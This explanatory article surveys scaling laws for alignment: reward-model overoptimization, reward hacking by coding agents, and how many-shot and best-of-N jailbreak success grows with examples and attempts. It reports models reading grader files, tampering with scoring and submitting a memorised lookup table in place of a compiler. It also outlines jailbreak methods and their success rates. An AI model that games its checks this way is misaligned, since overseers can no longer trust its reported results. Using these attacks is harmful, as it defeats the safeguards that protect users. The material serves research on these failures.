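# Scaling laws for alignment: reward overoptimization, adversarial robustness and jailbreaks

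## What these scaling laws measure, and Anthropic's 2021 study of model size and alignment

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts some quantity from scale, such as the size of a model, the data or computing power used to train it, or the number of attempts someone makes at a task. Researchers first fitted such formulas to how well language models, the systems behind chatbots, predict the next piece of a text. Since 2021, several groups have applied the method to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and to security against people who try to make them misbehave. If a measure of safety follows a known curve, developers can test small models and learn something about a large one before they build it.

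### Power laws, fits and forecasts

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They recorded each network's loss, which is high when the model gave low probability to the text that actually came next. Where data and training time were not the bottleneck, the loss L fell with the number of parameters N as

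L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13.

This is a power law, a relation of the form y = C·x^(−α). Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log C − α·log x, so a power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent α sets how steep the line is, and the intercept, log C, is its height at x = 1. In safety work, a remedy that lowers only the intercept reduces a problem by the same factor at every model size, while one that changes the exponent has a larger effect as models grow.

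Kaplan's exponent is small, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by only 0.95, and halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. Later fits often add a constant for the loss that scale can't remove. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, treats the formula as a local empirical model, not a theorem, because the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

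Claims about scaling also differ in strength, which the word "law" tends to hide. A trend means that some measure rises or falls across the sizes tested. A fit adds a formula with estimated exponents, but the formula has been checked only against the data used to choose it. A forecast is a curve that researchers fixed in advance and new data then matched. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a clear forecast. Shortly after training began, researchers fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models that had used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4 would, and the curve closely predicted GPT-4's final loss. Before training ended, they also registered predictions for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. These mostly held, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems.

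Scaling laws that predict loss well do not always predict scores on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance fell with scale, jumped suddenly, reversed direction, or was too noisy to show a pattern. One commonsense question-answering test scaled cleanly in one research group's set-up and erratically in another's. Most alignment measures are task scores of this sort, so a good fit on small models is weak evidence about large ones until someone tests the large ones too.

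### Reward models, RLHF and KL divergence

Developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they use the reward model to score the language model's answers and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

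A reward model, also called a preference model, is usually a language model modified to output a single score r for an answer. It is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer a person preferred. Training reduces the penalty log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)), which shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Only the gap between two scores is meaningful. A gap of 0 means a person is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a gap of 2 means a probability of about 88% that they would prefer the higher-scoring one.

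KL divergence measures how far training has moved a model from its starting point. If P is the new model's distribution over answers and Q is the old one's, the divergence is the sum over all answers x of P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)). This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. Two identical models have a divergence of 0, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Lambert explains that most RLHF implementations subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward to stop the model drifting into text that scores well but reads badly. The overoptimization curve in the next section shows how far optimisation can go before that happens.

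### Seven model sizes and one prompt

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how measures of alignment change with model size. Their working definition of an aligned AI was one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They trained seven language models, with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens (word fragments) each. The models are long obsolete, but the study's design is still useful because so little varied besides size.

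The main intervention took little effort. Two of the researchers wrote a 4,600-word prompt of 14 fictional conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, and placed it before whatever the model had to answer. They wrote it ad hoc, before building any of the tests, and none of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request. They also tried "context distillation", which meant fine-tuning a model to respond without the prompt as it would with it, using the KL divergence between the two output distributions as the training loss.

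For the central test, the researchers wrote about 200 comparisons, roughly fifty each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous category. Each paired a better answer with a worse one, and a model's score was how often it favoured the better one. To keep answer length from distorting the result, they measured how much the question raised each answer's probability rather than using the raw probability. Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. With it, scores were higher and rose faster with size, including on harmlessness, which the prompt's sample conversations never demonstrated. Context distillation also slightly improved the largest models' scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed so that larger models would do worse.

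The contrast was sharper for toxicity. Askell and colleagues had the models continue 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic text openings and scored the results with an automated detector. Without the prompt, toxicity rose steadily with model size on both kinds of opening. The prompt lowered it, and on toxic openings the reduction grew with model size, most visibly from about 12 billion parameters up. Tests on small models alone would have suggested that prompting hardly helps with toxic input. As the researchers acknowledged, automated detectors are biased and human annotators often disagree about toxicity, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its magnitude.

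The study also tested whether the prompt imposed an "alignment tax", the loss of ability that a model suffers when developers make it better behaved. On two Python programming tests, the prompt made the smaller models write noticeably worse code, while the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models wrote better code. This is encouraging, but the pattern did not hold on every test. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt imposed a small tax that did not depend much on model size, and trivial changes in formatting affected the scores far more than the prompt did. Prompting is also a milder intervention than retraining. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reviews later Anthropic work that found a similar split for RLHF on tests without worked examples, with a tax below about 10 billion parameters and a bonus at 13 and 52 billion.

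Human ratings came closest to a clean curve. Contractors conversed with two models at once and picked the more helpful and honest answer to each message, making about 6,000 comparisons in all. The researchers converted these into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. The scores rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the plateau to the raters, who were online crowdworkers with only brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly.

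That reading is plausible, given that the 52-billion-parameter model kept improving on other measures, but a proper test would have used more skilled raters. The distinction matters for everything that follows because a curve can flatten either when the model stops improving or when the measure can no longer detect improvement, and the curve alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

### Imitation, binary discrimination and ranked preferences

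The other half of the study compared ways of teaching a model good behaviour. In imitation learning, developers train the model only to reproduce good examples. They can instead train it on contrasts, for which Askell and colleagues distinguished two kinds of data. Binary discrimination uses data with one of two labels, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether an act is morally acceptable. Ranked preference modelling uses data in which quality runs along a scale, such as summaries of an article, where no summary is "correct" but most people can choose the better of two. Both used the same reward-model loss on pairs, so they differed in the kind of data.

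On the ranked datasets (summaries, commonsense story completions and the pleasantness of imagined scenarios), preference modelling did much better than imitation, and its lead often grew with model size. On the binary datasets, the two methods performed and scaled about the same. The researchers suggested that a preference model can learn from the whole range of ranked examples, whereas imitation must use either a few of the best or many mediocre ones. All three ranked datasets showed an advantage for preference modelling, which is somewhat reassuring, but three is a small number and the line between ranked and binary is blurry (code either passes its tests or not, but its quality is a matter of degree). On the coding task, imitation also had a head start because the models had already trained on a lot of similar Python. The researchers noted that another group had recently found a larger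 benefit from discrimination on mathematics problems, with thousands of times less training data.

In the coding experiment, the researchers generated 100 programs per problem, used the preference model to rank k of them, and measured how often the top-ranked program worked. With a perfect preference model, the success rate could only rise with k. For some models it did not rise, which Askell and colleagues called a robustness failure of preference modelling.

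Human comparisons are expensive, so the researchers also tried "preference model pre-training", in which the model first learns from millions of public judgements, drawn from votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. When models were then trained on only 500 pairs of task-specific data, this extra stage clearly improved accuracy for those above roughly 1 billion parameters but did little for smaller ones. The gain was smaller with 5,000 pairs.

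In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) addressed the open question of whether this kind of training itself follows a scaling law. They trained preference models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. On adversarial tests, where the model must spot answers that are polished but wrong or irrelevant, loss fell as a power law. On questions with checkable answers, mostly the larger models improved. The researchers found no scaling trend on tests of subjective human or AI preference. They attribute this partly to raters favoring longer or richer answers, which the preference models stopped favoring as training went on.

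### What the study left open, and newer measurements

By the standard above, nearly every result in the 2021 study is a trend. The researchers plotted scores against model size, mostly without estimating exponents, and made no forecasts. The central test was small, and the people who wrote it also wrote the prompt it was meant to evaluate. The researchers did not optimise a language model against the preference models, and the contractors used the assistant for help with tasks rather than trying to break it. Jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse, have their own curves, which depend on how hard the attacker tries.

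Better scores may also simply reflect more knowledge. Askell and colleagues said that they had not tried to separate alignment from capability, and that this probably affected their honesty questions most. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test to separate the two. They asked a model a factual question several times in neutral terms to establish what it believes, then gave it a task with an incentive to say something else, such as drafting a press statement. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's earlier answer, whether or not that answer was right. Across 27 models from five families, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty (1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly, −1 that they are opposite).

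This is the best evidence that the favourable trend of 2021 does not extend to honesty under pressure. It does not prove that size makes models less honest, because the 27 models differ in developer, data and fine-tuning as well as in compute, and Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores largely to design decisions. The scoring may also somewhat overstate the honesty of weak models, because a model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot count as lying about it.

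Canale measured how much work it takes to correct a model's bad behavior, rather than how badly the model behaves, and compared models only within single families. The study models this work as a·N^α, where N is model size. If α is below 1, correction takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to N. On Qwen2.5 models, an open family from Alibaba, between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, the compute needed to correct false answers barely changed with size (an exponent of −0.05), and the exponent for risky stated dispositions was 0.48. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the estimate was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to show whether the exponent is above or below 1. These results improve on the 2021 trends because Canale fitted scaling laws and registered the analysis plan in advance. However, the study used two-choice questions and only one training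 method per problem. For false answers and risky dispositions, the local slopes also rose towards 1 among the larger models, so it is risky to extrapolate the fits to bigger systems.

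## How far a reward model can be optimised before real quality falls

Developers who use RLHF train a language model to seek high scores from a reward model, which Askell and colleagues did not do with their preference models. A reward model only approximates what people want, so an answer may score highly because it is good or because its score is too high. A harder search for high scores turns up more of these overrated answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Past some point, pushing the score higher makes the answers worse, which researchers call overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) fitted formulas for where that point lies.

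### A reward model in place of human raters

Collecting enough human ratings to fit such a curve would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as the better one, and kept a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and the scores from these models are the proxy rewards. They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters (the "policy") against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

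The researchers optimised against the proxy reward in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the developer samples n answers to a prompt from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy step by step. The researchers measured how far each method had optimised by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they calculated it as KL = log n − (n−1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for 1,000 samples and about 10 for 60,000.

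Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is an upper bound on the divergence, not its exact value as earlier work had assumed. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The expression is accurate when each answer is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to repeat one. Long answers usually meet that condition, but very short ones may not.

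### The two laws and their peaks

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the average gold reward relative to the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. Gao and colleagues found that

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. A larger α means a faster rise, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper fall.

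For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β, and returns to zero at d = α/β. (A caption in the paper mislabels α/2β as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). This peak is very sensitive to the coefficients, since raising α/β by 1 multiplies the KL divergence there by about 7.4. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so the researchers did not expect it to hold near that point.

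The table shows the best-of-n law with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen only for illustration.

| Samples n | KL (nats) | d | Gold gain R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

Ten samples bring 72% of the largest possible gain, and going to 60,000, over forty times the number at the peak, loses only 7% of it. With coefficients like these, a developer using best-of-n would waste a lot of computing power long before doing much harm. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because, without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas under best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

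Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and only then ran the experiment to n = 60,000, where the curve still fit. They had therefore predicted the result in advance, which is rare in this field. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They chose it after trying several others, and tested it by fitting the early part of curves they had already collected and extrapolating to the rest.

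Both laws describe averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much less regular. In one example, the policy was given the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy reward was a sponge. Out of 100, it was a tornado, which had a far higher proxy reward than the sponge but a lower gold reward. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold reward than the sponge.

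### What moved the curve

Larger proxies helped, and for best-of-n both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for all sizes and only β fell as the proxies grew, which let Gao and colleagues predict the peak gold reward for a given proxy size. More data also helped, but the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same data four times did not help as much as training on four times as much data.

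Policy size had little effect on how far the reward model could be optimised before gold reward fell. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers acknowledged that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

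RLHF commonly uses a KL penalty, but in these experiments the penalty had no advantage over stopping training early. It made training settle at a smaller divergence without improving the gold reward at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding may depend heavily on training settings.

They also warned against using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. When gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

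### Noise, unfamiliar answers and manipulation

Gao and colleagues connected the coefficients to different ways Goodhart's law can operate. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent random noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will be, on average, only 1 point above average on gold, because noise accounts for the other point. The noise makes the gains smaller than the proxy suggests, but the average gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does. The researchers therefore tied this effect to α, which is smaller than the corresponding slope of the proxy reward.

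The fall after the peak must have another cause, and they attributed it mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. If this explanation is right, β measures how fragile the proxy is on unfamiliar text, and the decline in β with proxy size means that larger proxies are more robust. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment in the paper separates the two effects.

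None of this covers a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this but that later systems might be able to, and they warned that the laws could then break down. Their set-up also leaves out any difference between the gold reward and what people want.

### Fresh reward models and methods without one

If the problem is that the policy's answers are unfamiliar to the reward model, one remedy is to repeatedly collect new preferences on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. The reinforcement learning law predicts the effect. If a total distance d is split into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and if α and β stay the same and distances add up, then each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The sum over k rounds is d(α − β log d + β log k). Retraining therefore adds βd·log k compared with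 a single round, but it does not reduce the losses that α captures.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, though a little remained after four, and gains tailed off after about three rounds for most variants. Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked best. The smaller gains in later rounds agree with the logarithm, which rises by 0.69 from one round to two but by only 0.29 from three to four. However, the reward models also became more accurate over the rounds, so the assumption of constant coefficients probably fails.

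Many developers no longer use a separate reward model. Instead, they use direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a related method to adjust the language model so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested three of these methods on text summaries, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With the loosest constraints, quality peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

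Gao's reinforcement learning formula fit these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, essentially the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The rise and fall in quality is therefore better established than the logarithm in the formula. Smaller models overoptimised more. This need not contradict Gao's finding on policy size, because in DPO the language model is also its own reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger proxy, and larger proxies had helped in Gao's 2022 experiments.

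### What more preference data buys

Gao and colleagues never found a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes one in which the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy.

Their argument assumes that each possible answer's gold reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It gives two limits on how much reward a policy can gain, and the lower one applies. The first depends on K, the maximum number of nats the policy can move. A policy that starts with no information about rewards can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The best choice of t makes this σ√(2K), which accounts for the early rise of Gao's curves in proportion to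 √KL. The second limit depends on M, the number of comparisons in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the expected reward of all other answers stays average because the data contain no information about them. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2M draws, whose expected value grows only as σ√(2 log 2M). (The full theorem includes a factor for the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt.)

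The returns to data are poor. A 500-fold increase, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √log M by a factor of only 1.4. The theory also implies that K should grow by the same amount as log M, so this increase in data justifies about 6 more nats of optimisation.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √log M. √log M fitted clearly better only for the two larger proxies, which were tested with noise-free labels. The fits also include a free constant, so measured gains need not rise by exactly 1.4 times.

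The experiments only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, without human labels or policy training. The theorem gives an upper bound on the gain but does not describe the fall after the peak. Describing that fall still requires Gao's formulas.

### Judges that reason before they decide

Newer reward models often generate a verdict as text and may reason at length first. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) compared judges that reasoned before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answered directly. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But when the judges were used to train policies, the direct judge produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight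 matched settings. One reasoning judge even produced a better policy at an earlier stage of its training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than at a later stage, when it was 82.3%.

The reversal should make developers wary of choosing reward models by accuracy on a fixed test set, but it doesn't show that reasoning caused it. The two types of judge also differed in training method, and the gold judge answered directly, so it may have shared the direct judges' preferences. When a different model compared 80 pairs of outputs, it preferred those from policies trained with direct judges 42 times, which is close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with a direct judge had the same opening line when its gold rating peaked. A human reader would probably count that as overoptimization of the gold judge.

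Policy size also mattered here, unlike in 2022. Under reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and the 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320. The smaller policies were still near their best when training ended, around step 460.

### Agents and tasks with automatic checks

When AI agents write software, the proxy is often a set of tests instead of a reward model. Reward hacking means earning the reward by exploiting how it is measured, without doing the intended task. Two benchmarks from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether more advanced models do it less.

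*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. The hacking gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. Nearly all models passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps. The gap also tended to grow with project size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code length, though with a lot of scatter.

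*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts on tasks that they could solve honestly, such as reading the grader's files, tampering with the scoring or faking an intermediate result. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which shares its base model but went through heavy reinforcement learning.

These benchmarks measure different things. An agent that honestly builds a database whose features fail in combination has a large gap in SpecBench but no exploits in Thaman's log. Thaman counts an agent as an exploiter if it copies the answer from the grader's files, even though the answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most gaps came from features that did not work together, so their trend with capability largely reflects competence. Thaman's comparison does not show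 the effect of size, because the two DeepSeek models are equally large, and it does not isolate reinforcement learning from other differences in their training. Exploit rates also differed between models of similar capability. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 completed almost the same share of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. Every model's rate rose on harder versions of the tasks, and simple protections around the grader cut the average from 6.5% to 0.8%.

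SpecBench also contains an example of overoptimization by selection. An agent asked to write a C compiler produced a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a lookup table of memorised outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

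Experiments that vary size within one model family give better evidence on scale, but their results are mixed. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images, using a reward that favoured refusal. The share of outputs that a stronger model classed as hacking fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion, but 54.9% of the largest model's outputs were still worse than before training. A reward that also checked the content of the answer cut the largest model's hacking rate to 11.9%.

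*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result closer to Gao's. Policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained against a weak grader of medical answers, and the larger ones scored higher with a stronger panel of judges. But the panel rejected a growing share of the points that the weak grader newly awarded during training, and that share grew at a similar rate at all three sizes.

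*SimHack* (2026) describes a way to predict when reward hacking will begin, before reinforcement learning starts. The predictions carried over to other model sizes and learning rates. The paper recommends the method for comparing the risks of different training recipes, but not as an exact substitute for running them.

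## How jailbreak success grows with more examples and more attempts

Unlike overoptimization and reward hacking, which arise during training, jailbreaks come from users of the finished model. Researchers have fitted curves to how jailbreak success grows with the number of worked examples in one prompt and with the number of attempts at the same request.

### Many examples in one prompt

A model's context window is the most text it can process at once. During 2023 the largest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million, which made a new kind of attack practical. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and put the real request at the end. Each dialogue is called a shot. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, the attack failed at 5 shots and worked consistently at 256. On questions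 that test for malevolent personality traits, about 128 shots were enough for the attack to work on all five models in the study, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

A count of successes is no use for fitting a curve until the attack starts to work. The researchers therefore recorded the probability P that the model assigned to particular harmful answers, written in advance. Suppose that extra shots raise this probability from one in a trillion to one in a million. Someone who samples a thousand answers will almost certainly see no success in either case, but −log P falls from 27.6 to 13.8. Averaged over many requests, it followed

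−log P(harmful answer) = C·n^(−α) + K,

where n is the number of shots and K is a floor that the curve approaches as n grows. If K is 0, this is a power law, with exponent α and intercept log C. A developer can then measure the line at a few shots, where the model still refuses everything, and estimate how many shots would break it. The estimate is rough, because a model can comply in many different words and P covers only the answers chosen in advance.

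Anil and colleagues proposed that the attack works through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its parameters. They found curves of the same form on six harmless tests, including trivia and commonsense questions. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples. If the attack and in-context learning share a mechanism, developers will find it hard to remove the weakness without damaging a useful ability. The evidence for a shared mechanism is suggestive at best, since unrelated processes can produce the same kind of curve, as simple averaging does with repeated attempts.

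The difference between the exponent and the intercept matters a lot in practice. If K = 0 and the attack works once −log P reaches T, the attacker needs n = (C/T)^(1/α) shots. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Case | C/T | α | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 | 0.5 | 256 |
| C doubled | 32 | 0.5 | 1,024 |
| α halved | 16 | 0.25 | 65,536 |

An attacker who needed 256 examples would need four times as many, or 1,024, if C doubled, and 256 squared, or 65,536, if α halved. At 200 tokens per example, 1,024 examples fit easily into a window of a million tokens, but 65,536 would need about 13 million.

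Anil and colleagues tracked Claude models through supervised and reinforcement learning and found that this ordinary safety training raised the intercept, C, but did not lower α. They found the same when they trained directly against the attack by rewarding or demonstrating harmless answers after up to ten shots. A higher intercept may be enough to protect a model with a short context window. However, the researchers also found that an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining many-shot prompts with another jailbreak.

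A much simpler defence, placing warning text before and after the prompt, did better in one test. It cut the success rate of 205-shot prompts asking for help with deception from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. The researchers had not yet measured how the warning affects the model's performance in ordinary use, and they reported attack success rates with the warning but no new exponent.

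Later work suggests that training can change the exponent, at least over a short range. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate answer. The slope flattened on all four test sets, and on three of them extra shots no longer helped the attacker. The model could still learn harmless tasks from examples, which counts against the worry that a fix must damage in-context learning. It also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

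The two results conflict less than they appear to. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks about as long as the ones they tested (up to 48 shots), whereas Anil and colleagues trained on ten shots and tested on up to 30. Training may flatten the curve only for the attack lengths it includes. On the test set where some slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would start working again at about 256 shots, too many to fit in the context window they used. Both studies used models that are now old, so they don't establish the exponent for the leading models of 2026.

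### Many attempts at one request

An attacker can also keep retrying the same request. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) resent each request with random superficial changes until the model gave a harmful answer or the budget of N attempts ran out. (The name resembles best-of-n sampling, but here the selection is for harmfulness instead of high reward.) They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set. With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 attempts, it succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while asking that model once without any changes worked 0.6% of the time.

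The share of requests broken within N attempts followed

−log(success rate) = a·N^(−b).

The exponent b was similar for many of the models, but the intercept varied a lot. Curves fitted to 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 7,200 or 10,000 with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The researchers made these predictions for attacks they had already run, so this was a weaker test than Gao's best-of-n forecast. The predictions were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

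The formula is surprising because repeated attempts at a single request should not produce a power law. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1−p)^N, which falls exponentially. At p = 1%, the chance that all fail is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data from Hughes and colleagues and confirmed this exponential fall for individual requests.

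The power law comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty. In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then the integral of (1−p)^N over that range, which is exactly 1/(N+1). After 99 attempts, 1% of requests are still unbroken on average, and after 999 attempts, 0.1%. A typical request, with p = 0.5, has long since given way: the chance that it survives 99 attempts is about 10^(−30). Nearly all the remaining failures come from requests where p is around 1/N or less, and each tenfold increase in N leaves about a tenth as many of them. (When failure is rare, −log(success rate) is almost equal to the failure rate, so this is the law that Hughes and colleagues fitted, with b = 1.)

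Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b requires the density of requests near p = 0 to behave like p^(b−1), where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If b is below 1, very resistant requests are concentrated near zero and success grows slowly. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow the power law because it had no very resistant requests. The attack succeeded on every request within the attempt budget, and the success rate rose faster than any power law allows.

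The exponent b therefore depends on the test set as well as the model. Adding a few hundred requests that a model almost never answers would lower b without making the model safer on the other requests. Exponents from studies with different requests, attacks or judges are not comparable.

### The dispute over the curve's shape

Three papers from 2026 accept the averaging explanation and disagree about the most resistant requests.

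Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family that includes the even spread as a special case. For large N, this gives a power law with a fixed exponent α. If a developer has measured the failure rate at n attempts, the failure rate at N attempts is that figure multiplied by (n/N)^α. With α = 0.4, for instance, a failure rate of 20% at 100 attempts becomes 8% at 1,000. (One passage in the paper describes a small α as rapid growth in risk, which is the reverse of what the formula implies.)

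Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as exact, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that if 100 attempts at a request fail, all later ones will too. They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. At 1,000 attempts, random changes reached a 93% success rate, compared with 75% for the trained model.

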